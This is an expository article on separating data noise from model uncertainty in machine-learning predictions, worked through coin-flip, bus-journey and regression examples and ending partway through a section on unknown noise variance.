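# Data noise and model uncertainty in machine-learning predictions

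## The predictive distribution and the two sources of its spread

In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with prediction, a computer fits a model to examples whose inputs and outcomes are both known. The fitted model then predicts outcomes for inputs whose outcomes are unknown. For example, it might predict a steel bar's yield strength from its composition and heat treatment, or a diagnosis from an X-ray.

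Predictions of this kind are uncertain for two reasons. Steel bars made from the same recipe vary in strength, so even someone with the right model of the recipe could not predict the next bar's strength exactly. This variation is *data noise*. The records are also limited, so several models can fit them about equally well but predict different strengths for the next bar. Doubt about which model is right is *model uncertainty*. Researchers often call data noise "aleatoric" uncertainty and model uncertainty "epistemic" uncertainty.

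### Predicting with a distribution

A model can predict the strength of a bar with one best guess, say 350 megapascals, or with a *predictive distribution*, which gives a probability for each value the outcome might take, given the data and the input. Suppose two models give bell-shaped distributions centred on 350 megapascals, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with 40. If a builder needs a strength of at least 300, the chance that the bar is too weak is below one in a million under the narrow distribution and about 11 percent under the wide one. The builder could not see this difference from the best guess alone, which is the same in both cases.

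A forecaster may also not know how the forecast will be used. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) gives the example of a scientist who measures the yield strength of steel without knowing which decisions will depend on the measurement. A full distribution lets each user weigh the possible outcomes by their own gains and losses.

Two numbers commonly summarise how spread out a distribution is. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For an outcome that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The *entropy*, $-\sum p \log p$, depends only on the probabilities, so it also works for labels such as "cat" and "dog". Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give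 it in nats. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the nine-in-ten coin has about 0.47 bits.

The notation is standard. An input is $x$, an outcome is $y$, and $D$ is the data, meaning the recorded pairs of inputs and outcomes. The letter $M$ stands for a model in the sense of a form: which inputs matter, what kind of function links them to the outcome, and what shape the noise has. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers inside that form. A straight-line model has a slope, an intercept and a size of scatter; a large neural network has billions of weights. Bayesian statistics connects these with three further quantities:

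- The *likelihood* $p(D \mid \theta, M)$ is the probability that the model, with given parameters, assigns to the data. The description of the noise sits here.
- The *prior* $p(\theta \mid M)$ is the probability given to parameter values before the data come in.
- The *posterior* $p(\theta \mid D, M)$ is the probability given to them afterwards. Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplying likelihood and prior and rescaling the product so that it totals one.

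The predictive distribution itself is $p(y \mid x, D, M)$. Where only one model is in play, $M$ usually drops out of the formulas.

### Two forecasters and one coin

Coin flipping is about the simplest case in which both sources of uncertainty appear. There is no input, and the outcome is either heads or tails. In the model, every flip lands heads with the same probability $\theta$, independently of the others, so a particular sequence with $s$ heads and $f$ tails has probability $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$ (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011).

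Forecaster F knows that the coin is fair, so $\theta = 1/2$. Forecaster U has never seen the coin flipped and has a uniform prior on its bias, $p(\theta) = 1$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so a bias between 0.1 and 0.2 is as probable as one between 0.5 and 0.6.

For the next flip, F gives heads a probability of 1/2. U has to average over all the possible biases, and gets

$$\int_0^1 \theta \, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

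The two forecasts are identical, so they have the same variance (0.25) and entropy (1 bit). Neither number distinguishes F, which has complete information about the coin, from U, which has none.

For two heads in a row, F multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 and gets 1/4. U cannot do the same, because the flips are independent only for someone who already knows $\theta$. U has to work out the chance of two heads for each possible bias, which is $\theta^2$, and average that:

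$$\int_0^1 \theta^2 \, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In general, F gives a run of $n$ heads the probability $1/2^n$, and U gives it $1/(n+1)$. For ten heads, these probabilities are 1/1024 and 1/11, which differ by a factor of 93. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) shows that under a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally probable. Ten flips have eleven possible counts, and "all heads" is one of them, so U gives it a probability of 1/11.

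Calculating the same answer one flip at a time shows where the difference arises. After one head, U's posterior is $2\theta$, so biases towards heads have become more probable and the chance of a second head rises to 2/3, while F's forecast stays at 1/2 whatever the flips show. U's probability of two heads is therefore half of 2/3, or 1/3, as before. After $n$ heads in a row, U's posterior is $(n+1)\theta^n$ and the probability of another head is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which approaches one as $n$ grows but never reaches it. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) plots this result for growing $n$. It is known as Laplace's rule of succession, and Laplace notoriously used it to put the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1826214/1826215.

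| Forecast | F: bias known to be 1/2 | U: uniform prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next flip | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on both of two flips | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One head and one tail, in either order | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads on all of ten flips | 1/1024 | 1/11 |
| Heads on the next flip, after one head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads on the next flip, after ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| Standard deviation of the number of heads in ten flips | 1.6 | 3.2 |

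The difference in the last row matters over many flips. Noise averages out, but ignorance of the bias does not, because the same unknown bias affects every flip. The standard deviation of the share of heads in a thousand flips is 1.6 percentage points for F and still about 29 for U.

All of F's uncertainty is data noise. U's forecast contains data noise too, since most coins that U considers possible would land unpredictably, but it also contains model uncertainty. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) makes the general point that uncertainty about a future flip is purely aleatory when $\theta$ is known, whereas a predictive distribution based on data also includes doubt about $\theta$.

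A *marginal* prediction forecasts one outcome, and a *joint* prediction forecasts several outcomes together. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The marginal prediction for either coin is 50:50. For two flips, the joint prediction for the fair coin gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4, while the joint prediction for the one-sided coin gives 1/2 to two heads, 1/2 to two tails and 0 to one of each.

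This can also happen when the forecasts are not 50/50. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents. One believes that each flip independently has a 2/3 probability of heads. The other believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any one flip, but the first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, and the second gives it 1/3.

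Image classifiers have the same problem. When a conventional neural network splits its probability evenly between two labels, the image may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the marginal prediction is the same in both cases, but a joint prediction over two labels for the same image can differ.

### Where the two words come from

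The distinction is about as old as the mathematics of probability. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, reviews the philosopher Ian Hacking's account, in which the modern concept appeared around 1660 and meant both a degree of belief and a frequency in the world. Critics have since found the elements Hacking identified in much older texts on rhetoric and divination, so the date is debatable. People still switch between the two meanings. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain may express how sure the meteorologists are, or it may mean that rain fell on 70 percent of similar days in the past. Hacking called the frequency sense "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* notes. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.

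Earthquake analysts have widely used the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" since the 1980s, and the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) adopted them in its guidance for nuclear sites in the 1990s. SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) uses these terms because the alternatives, including "uncertainty", each have several meanings. In the committee's thought experiment, thousands of years of earthquake records for a site would remove almost all epistemic uncertainty, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance.

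Current engineering practice is much the same. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those four numbers are exactly right, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027. This probability reflects only aleatory uncertainty. In practice the four numbers are estimates, and the failure probability depends on them. If the mean load were really 25, the failure probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high.

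Machine learning took the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" from engineering. A few machine-learning researchers used them in the early 2010s. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), three works from 2016 and 2017 made them popular. One of these, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the model, which enough data can explain away. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers have since attached several different mathematical quantities to each word. Researchers also disagree about whether "reducible with more data" is the right test for epistemic uncertainty.

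### Three meanings of "model uncertainty"

The phrase "model uncertainty" causes more confusion than "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because authors use it in at least three ways. A reader who applies a result from one literature to another can easily get it wrong. Kendall and Gal mean uncertainty about the weights of a neural network whose design is fixed. SSHAC uses the phrase in nearly the opposite way, for doubts about the form of the model and the systematic errors that a wrong form causes, and calls doubts about the model's parameter values "parametric uncertainty". Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use it for all epistemic uncertainty, including the effects of limited data, unstable training and misspecification, which is the gap that would remain between the truth and the best available model even with unlimited data.

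From here on, *model uncertainty* means uncertainty about which model describes the data. It consists of *parameter uncertainty*, which concerns the values of $\theta$ within a given model form, and *structural uncertainty*, which concerns the form $M$ itself. *Misspecification* is the condition in which no model under consideration matches the process that produced the data.

In the coin example, U's doubt about the bias is parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether the person flipping is swapping coins between flips is structural uncertainty. If the coins are being swapped and every model on the forecaster's list assumes a single coin, the whole list is misspecified. The forecaster's posterior for $\theta$ may still narrow with every flip, so the forecaster grows more confident in a single bias even though there is more than one coin.

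### Why the source matters for a decision

The source of the uncertainty may not matter for a single bet. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, by a National Research Council panel that reviewed SSHAC's work, observes that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the flip, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, and after the flip but before seeing the result, when it is all epistemic. The source matters when the forecaster can do something other than bet immediately.

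One option is to gather more data. Another thousand flips would give F no new information about the coin's bias but would let U estimate it almost exactly. The next flip would still be just as random. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses this contrast to explain the two terms. Another option is to abstain and pass the case to someone else, which helps if that person has knowledge the model lacks, but not if the outcome is noisy for anyone who sees the same input.

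The source of the spread also matters when choosing actions in sequence or in combination. Suppose a player wants as many heads as possible in ten flips and can choose before each flip between the fair coin and the one-sided coin that Osband and colleagues describe. Using only the fair coin yields five heads on average. Trying the one-sided coin first, and keeping it only if it lands heads, yields 7.25. Wen and colleagues find the same effect in film recommendation. Their system suggests two films to a user who belongs to one of two types, without knowing which, and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. If it suggests two middling films, each with a 62 percent chance of pleasing the user, a user of either type has a more than 10 percent chance of liking neither. If it suggests one film made for each type, each film has only a 50 percent chance of pleasing the user, but the pair succeeds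 almost every time.

The source of the spread also matters when a decision is expensive to reverse. The panel that reviewed SSHAC gives the example of a facility whose estimated earthquake hazard may later rise above a regulatory limit. Retrofitting would then cost a great deal, while a fall in the estimate would save little. The builder therefore has reason to ask how far new evidence could move the estimate, which can differ widely between two sites with the same estimated hazard today.

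## How noise in the data enters a prediction

Data noise enters a prediction through the likelihood. For a single outcome, the likelihood is $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the outcome $y$ at the input $x$. Under this model, the data noise at $x$ is the spread of this distribution over $y$. The spread depends on the process that produced the data, the information in the input, and the functions the model can represent.

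### What produces the noise

Measurement error is one cause of noise in the data. Suppose steel bars made from one recipe vary in strength with a standard deviation of 8 megapascals, and the testing machine adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 megapascals. Independent variances add, so the recorded strengths have a variance of 64 + 36 = 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A model fitted to these records predicts the next recorded strength, with a standard deviation of 10. A builder cares about the bar's actual strength, which has a standard deviation of only 8, but nobody can work out that figure from these records without measuring the machine's error separately.

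In classification, labellers often disagree. If seven of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray, and the dataset keeps one of the ten opinions at random, the recorded label has a 70 percent chance of being "pneumonia". No forecast of that label can have a better than 70 percent chance of being right, even though the patient either has pneumonia or does not. Careless labelling adds noise to easy images too. If labellers pick the wrong one of two labels 5 percent of the time, the right forecast never gives a recorded label a probability above 95 percent.

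Noise also comes from causes that the input leaves out. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, list unresolved wind fluctuations, sensor noise and variability in the turbine's power curve as sources of noise. They also built an artificial dataset in which $y = x \sin x + xz + \epsilon$, where $z$ and $\epsilon$ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3. For a model that sees only $x$, the noise variance is $0.09x^2 + 0.09$, which rises from 0.09 at $x = 0$ to 9.09 at $x = 10$. Adding $z$ to the input would leave a noise variance of 0.09 at every $x$.

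Errors in the inputs, unlike errors in the outcomes, change the relationship a model learns. Suppose $y = 2u + e$, where $u$ is normally distributed with variance 1 and $e$ has variance 0.04, but the records contain $x = u + d$, where the measurement error $d$ has variance 0.25. A recorded value of 1 comes, on average, from a true value of 0.8, because true values near zero are more common than values further out. The line that best predicts $y$ from $x$ has a slope of 1.6 instead of 2, and the variance around it is 0.84 instead of 0.04. This slope and variance are correct for future predictions if the same instrument measures the inputs. If a better instrument replaces it, both will be wrong.

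### Noise models for numbers and for labels

For numerical outcomes, the usual model is

$$y = f(x) + e,$$

where $f$ gives the mean and $e$ is random with mean zero. The simplest version gives $e$ the same variance everywhere, which statisticians call *homoscedastic* noise. In the *heteroscedastic* version the variance depends on $x$, as it does in Chen and Yu's artificial data.

Many networks are trained with a loss function that implies a noise model, even if their users never specified one. *Halo* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, points out that minimising the squared error amounts to maximising a Gaussian likelihood with constant variance. Minimising the absolute error likewise amounts to maximising the likelihood of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. A user who wants a predictive distribution from a network trained on squared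 error can therefore use the average squared error as the variance, but the distribution will have the same width at every input.

A classifier's predicted class probabilities are its model of the label noise. Training minimises $-\log p(\text{recorded label})$. If 70 percent of the labels at some input are "cat", predicting "cat" with probability 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the label frequency, so a classifier needs no separate output for the noise.

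*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compares a two-class classifier with a regression network that outputs a mean and a variance. The classifier computes a score, which is zero on the boundary between the classes, and converts it to a probability. If the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then half a unit from the boundary it is between −1 and 1, and the probability of either class is at most 0.73. A smooth classifier therefore cannot give either class a high probability close to the boundary. The regression network has no similar constraint, so its mean can be smooth while its variance is far too small.

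### How a network learns to output a variance

No training example comes with a variance attached, yet a network can learn one. David Nix and Andreas Weigend published the standard recipe in 1994. The network has two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $s^2(x)$, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood. Without its constant term, the loss for one example is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log s^2(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2s^2(x)}.$$

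The second term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so a larger variance makes any given error cheaper. The first term grows with the variance, which stops the network from making every error cheap. For an example whose outcome lies 2 units from the predicted mean, the balance looks like this:

| Predicted variance | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
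| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance as $(v - e^2)/2v^2$, where $v$ is the variance and $e$ is the error. The derivative is negative when the variance is smaller than the squared error, so gradient descent raises the variance, and positive when the variance is larger, so gradient descent lowers it.

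If the network trained on a single example, it would only learn to output that example's squared error as its variance. When many examples have similar inputs, some raise the predicted variance and others lower it, and these effects balance when the variance equals the examples' average squared error. If the predicted mean is right and the outcomes scatter around it with variance 0.04, the variance output settles at 0.04.

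### How a large variance can stall the fit

The same division by the variance also affects how the network learns the mean, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu - y)/s^2$. Suppose a badly fitted point has an error of 1 and a well-fitted point has an error of 0.01, and the predicted variance at each point equals the squared error, which gives variances of 1 and 0.0001. The derivative then has a magnitude of 1 at the badly fitted point and 100 at the well-fitted one. Under squared error, the derivative would instead be 100 times larger at the badly fitted point.

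Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training with the Gaussian loss can fail even on a simple problem. They trained a network to fit the curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error, the network reached the best fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it was still far from that fit after 10 million updates, and changing the optimiser or the architecture did not help.

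In Seitzer and colleagues' explanation of the failure, the network first finds roughly the best straight line through the wave and sets its variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so training does little to bend it. Eventually the network starts to follow the curve in one region, where the variance shrinks and the points gain weight. Points elsewhere then have relatively less weight, so their region becomes even harder to learn. They calculated that this weighting was equivalent to sampling each neglected point with a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

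A region of the data can look noisy because the network has not learned it yet. In a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it, the network assigned high variances to a fraction of the data and in effect ignored it. That fraction contained the most important cases, those with physical interactions.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a remedy, β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by $s^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing derivatives. At $\beta = 0$ this is the original loss, and at $\beta = 1$ the mean gets the same updates as under squared error. They recommend 0.5 as a starting point. On the sliding task, that setting cut the typical error from 0.019 to 0.006. It was statistically as accurate as the best method on 7 of 12 standard regression datasets, compared with 5 for the original loss and all 12 for plain squared error,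 so learning a variance still reduced accuracy on some datasets.

Down-weighting is useful when the variance reflects actual noise. Kendall and Gal regarded it as an advantage because it reduces the influence of outliers on a network. *Halo* reports that forecasting networks made better point predictions when they also learned the scale of their errors. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) warns that a network may raise its variance instead of improving its mean, but in its comparison the Gaussian loss still gave more accurate predictions than squared error.

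More recent evidence suggests that the stall is less common than the sine example implies. Jordahn and colleagues trained large networks on molecular properties, the ages of people in photographs, and tables of housing and music data. They mostly did not see the stall when they trained until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, which can happen while the mean is still poor.

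That cannot explain the sine result, where 10 million updates did not help. The problem also persists in small networks. Chen and Yu trained ensembles of networks with two layers of 32 units on 500 artificial examples. At $x = 10$, where the true standard deviation is about 3, networks trained with the ordinary loss predicted about 4, and setting $\beta$ to 0.5 removed most of the excess. For a practitioner with a large network and plenty of training time, the stall is probably a smaller risk than the opposite failure.

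### How the variance can collapse

A network with enough parameters can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The errors are then zero, so the second term of the loss vanishes, and the first term falls without limit as the predicted variance shrinks. For example, it falls from −2.3 at a variance of 0.01 to −4.6 at 0.0001. The network therefore learns to predict almost no noise, even though new outcomes will scatter as widely as before.

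The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a penalty on complicated functions. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) studies how much is needed and where. It replaces the networks with idealised smooth functions and proves that the loss has no finite minimum unless both the mean and the variance are penalised. If only the variance is penalised, the mean curve can still run through all the data, and then even a constant variance can shrink to zero. If only the mean is penalised, the curve may be smooth, but the variance can still shrink to zero wherever the curve happens to meet the data.

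Wong-Toi and colleagues then varied two settings, the total strength of the penalties and the share that falls on the mean. With weak penalties on the mean, the mean curves fitted the noise. With stronger ones, the mean was nearly flat and the networks assigned the real pattern in the data to the variance. Both functions were reasonable only in a fairly narrow range between these extremes, and some of its borders were sharp. Near those borders, networks with identical settings and data sometimes overfitted and sometimes underfitted depending only on their random starting weights, so the data alone did not determine how much of the variation the networks treated as noise.

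According to the theory, it may be enough to search for good penalties along a single line of settings instead of a whole grid. Wong-Toi and colleagues compared this search with β-NLL on six datasets. The models it found predicted standard deviations closer to the actual errors on five of the six, but their means were more accurate on only three, equally accurate on one and less accurate on two. On the housing data, their mean squared error was 1.22. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1 on data standardised in this way, so the search had probably chosen a model that treated most of the signal as noise.

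Jordahn and colleagues avoid having to balance the two outputs against each other by fitting them to different data. They train the mean alone, freeze it, and then fit the variance on examples that were not used to train the mean, so memorisation cannot shrink the errors on them. For one molecular property, 200 such examples were enough for the method to beat networks that had learned both outputs together. The method matched or beat its competitors on most datasets, though β-NLL did better on the California housing data.

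### Why misfit counts as noise

Held-out data prevents a network from underestimating its errors, but it does not show why the errors occur. One possible cause is that the model has the wrong form. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ plus noise of variance 0.04, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line $a + bx$ with constant noise variance.

With unlimited data, the fit can be worked out exactly. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best slope is $b = 0$. The best intercept is the average of $x^2$, which is 1/3. The line therefore misses the true mean by $x^2 - 1/3$, and the average square of this gap is

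$$\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{45} \approx 0.089,$$

since $x^4$ averages 1/5. The noise is independent of the gap, so the two variances add. The estimated noise variance tends to $0.04 + 4/45 \approx 0.129$, more than three times the truth.

As the number of examples grows, the uncertainty about the fitted line shrinks toward zero. The standard error of the intercept is about $\sqrt{0.129/n}$, which is 0.036 for 100 examples and 0.0004 for a million. A forecaster who fitted this model to a million examples would report almost no parameter uncertainty and a large amount of irreducible noise, but about two-thirds of that "noise" is a curve that a better model would have predicted.

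Checking the model's errors over all inputs together would not reveal the mistake. The model's central 95 percent range runs from −0.37 to 1.04 at every input, and about 4 percent of all outcomes fall outside it, close to the expected 5 percent. But at $x = 1$, where the outcomes centre on 1, about 43 percent fall outside. To notice this, the forecaster would have to check the errors at different inputs separately.

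Letting the variance depend on $x$ does not solve the problem either. For any fixed mean, the expected Gaussian loss is lowest when

$$s^2(x) = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (m(x) - \mu(x))^2,$$

where $m(x)$ is the true mean. The second term is the squared misfit, and the loss contains nothing that distinguishes it from the first. In the example, the best line is still flat but drops from 0.33 to about 0.21, because the loss now gives less weight to the ends of the curve. The estimated variance at $x = 1$ becomes about 0.66, over sixteen times the true noise. What a model reports as noise is whatever variation its mean leaves unexplained.

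Standard Bayesian inference assumes that some setting of a model's parameters is right, so it ignores misspecification. This matters most where the true noise is small. Swinburne (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, analyses models that imitate nearly deterministic simulations, such as calculations of how atoms behave. If the model is too simple to match the simulation, its parameter uncertainty still vanishes as the data grow, but its errors remain. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, conclude that misspecification, rather than a shortage of data, is now the main source of uncertainty in many models of the forces between atoms.

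### A learned variance where the labels have no noise

Atomistic models also allow a direct test of what a learned variance measures. Repeating a quantum-chemistry calculation for the same arrangement of atoms gives the same energy, so the true noise variance is zero if the input describes the arrangement completely.

Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained networks with the Gaussian loss to output an energy and a variance for such data. Some networks trained only on 5,000 energies computed with an accurate method that requires a lot of computation. Others trained first on 50,000 energies from a method that requires less computation, then on the accurate set. Tolloso and colleagues trained ten networks for each condition on each of five data splits, and tested them on familiar molecules, new molecules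 and atomic arrangements with higher energies than any in training.

The networks learned to predict a variance even though the labels contained no noise, and arrangements with a larger predicted variance tended to have larger errors. Since noise cannot explain this variance, Tolloso and colleagues interpret it as a local average of the squared training errors, whether these come from too little data, the wrong model form or incomplete training.

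The predicted variance was much less reliable for estimating the size of errors than for ranking them. As training on the accurate energies went on, the training errors and the predicted variance both kept shrinking, though true noise would not have changed with the length of training. Errors on new arrangements barely improved. By the end of the second training stage, the predicted variance on unseen data was between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error, or even less. Using the version of each network that did best on validation data reduced this underestimate, and it meant stopping after one to three passes through the accurate set.

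Tolloso and colleagues also tested whether new data would help where the predicted variance was high. They chose 500 arrangements from a pool of 2,500 high-energy ones, either at random or by largest predicted variance, and added accurate energies for them. After more training, the networks that had started on energies that took less computation had errors more than 2 millielectronvolts per atom lower with selection by variance than with random selection. Their starting error was about 59 millielectronvolts per atom. The variance was meant to estimate noise, but it was also high in places where the networks could still improve with more data.

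## How uncertainty about parameters enters a prediction

Limited data are consistent with many parameter settings, and each setting gives its own predictive distribution. Bayesian prediction averages these distributions, weighting each one by the posterior probability of its setting.

### Averaging over the posterior

The average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The forecaster wants the distribution of $y$ alone, so they start from the joint distribution of $y$ and $\theta$ and integrate over $\theta$:

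$$p(y \mid x, D, M) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta, D, M)\, p(\theta \mid x, D, M)\, d\theta.$$

Two assumptions simplify this. For someone who knows $\theta$, the old data add nothing about a new outcome, so $D$ drops out of the first factor. A new input without its outcome adds nothing about $\theta$, so $x$ drops out of the second. The result is the *predictive integral*:

$$p(y \mid x, D, M) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid D, M)\, d\theta.$$

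The integral is also a recipe for simulating outcomes:

1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the posterior.
2. Draw an outcome from the likelihood with that value.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue until the outcomes form a smooth histogram.

Each simulated outcome needs its own draw of $\theta$. A million outcomes simulated from a single draw vary only because of the data noise at that value of $\theta$.

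A *plug-in prediction* replaces the posterior with one best estimate $\hat\theta$ and uses $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta, M)$. Most neural networks predict this way, because training produces a single set of weights. Others learn from many artificial datasets to output an approximation of the whole integral in one pass. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this kind.

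### Estimating a mean from four journeys

Suppose a commuter's bus journey times vary around a fixed average $\theta$, with normally distributed noise of variance 4 (a standard deviation of 2 minutes). The commuter knows the variance but not the average. The commuter times four journeys and gets a mean of 30 minutes.

With a flat prior, which gives every value of $\theta$ the same weight, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. As a function of $\theta$, the likelihood of $n$ journeys with mean $\bar y$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ is proportional to

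$$\exp\left(-\frac{n(\theta - \bar y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is a bell curve around $\bar y$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$, which is 4/4 = 1 here. The next journey equals $\theta$ plus independent noise, so their variances add. The predictive distribution is normal with mean 30 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. After a single journey the predictive variance would be 4 + 4 = 8, and after a hundred it would be 4.04.

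The plug-in prediction has the same mean but a variance of 4. Its 95 percent interval is 30 ± 3.9 minutes, compared with 30 ± 4.4 for the Bayesian prediction. If many commuters each timed four journeys and used the plug-in interval, about 92 percent of their intervals would contain the next journey time. The error is larger for rare events. The probability of a journey longer than 38 minutes is about 1 in 32,000 under the plug-in prediction and about 1 in 5,800 under the Bayesian prediction.

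*Admissible predictive density estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) compares the two kinds of prediction by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average, over outcomes from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the predicted density, and it is zero when the prediction matches the true distribution. The paper cites John Aitchison's 1975 result that, for normal data with an unknown mean and known noise variance, the flat-prior Bayesian prediction has a lower expected divergence than the plug-in prediction, whatever the true mean is.

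For the bus journeys, the expected divergence is $1/(2n)$ for the plug-in prediction and $\tfrac12\log(1 + 1/n)$ for the Bayesian one. These are 0.500 and 0.347 nats after one journey, 0.125 and 0.112 after four, and almost identical after a hundred. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) finds the same pattern more generally: with $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, the largest term of the expected divergence is $p/(2n)$ for both kinds of prediction, and averaging over parameter values improves only the smaller terms. Averaging therefore matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data.

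When the unknown mean has three or more dimensions, another prior gives better predictions than the flat prior whatever the true mean is, so Aitchison's result does not make the flat prior the best one. Brown and colleagues prove that any forecasting rule that no other rule beats in this sense must average over some prior, though the prior's total weight may be infinite.

### The law of total variance

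The sum 4 + 1 is an instance of a general rule. For a fixed input, let $\mu(\theta)$ and $\sigma^2(\theta)$ be the mean and variance of the outcome when the parameters are $\theta$, and let $m$ be the average of $\mu(\theta)$ over the posterior. The distance of an outcome from $m$ has two parts:

$$y - m = (y - \mu(\theta)) + (\mu(\theta) - m).$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For any fixed $\theta$, the factor $\mu(\theta) - m$ is a constant and $y - \mu(\theta)$ averages zero, so the product averages zero too. Averaging the two squares over the posterior gives the *law of total variance*:

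$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D, M) = \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2(\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}[\mu(\theta)].$$

The predictive variance is the expected noise variance plus the variance of the predicted mean. If roadworks add independent noise of variance 9 to future journeys, the expected noise variance rises from 4 to 13, but the variance of the predicted mean stays at 1. Chen and Yu note that added noise has this effect in general.

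The law also shows the difference between the two forecasters who gave a coin a 50 percent chance of heads. For the one who knew that the coin was fair, the variance of the outcome is 1/4, all of it noise. For the one with a uniform prior, the expected noise variance is the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 1/6, and the variance of $\theta$ is 1/12, for the same total of 1/4. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the variance of $\theta$ falls to 0.0024. Fortini and colleagues use the same coin model to show that this variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of flips.

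*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) was an early application of the law to Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Nobody can compute the two terms exactly for such a network, but *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) gives the standard estimate from sampled parameters. Suppose three draws from the posterior predict mean journey times of 28, 30 and 32 minutes, with noise variances of 3, 4 and 5. The average noise variance is 4, the variance of the three means is about 2.7, and the estimated predictive variance is about 6.7. A reliable estimate needs more draws, but the calculation is the same.

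The law is exact for any distribution with a finite variance, but both terms depend on the model. If the model has the wrong form, the expected noise variance can include misfit, as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve.

### When the noise variance is also unknown

The commuter would not normally know the noise variance either. Suppose they estimate it from the same four journeys and get a sample standard deviation $s$ of 2 minutes. Four journeys are too few to estimate a variance precisely, so the true standard deviation could easily be 1.5 or 4 minutes.

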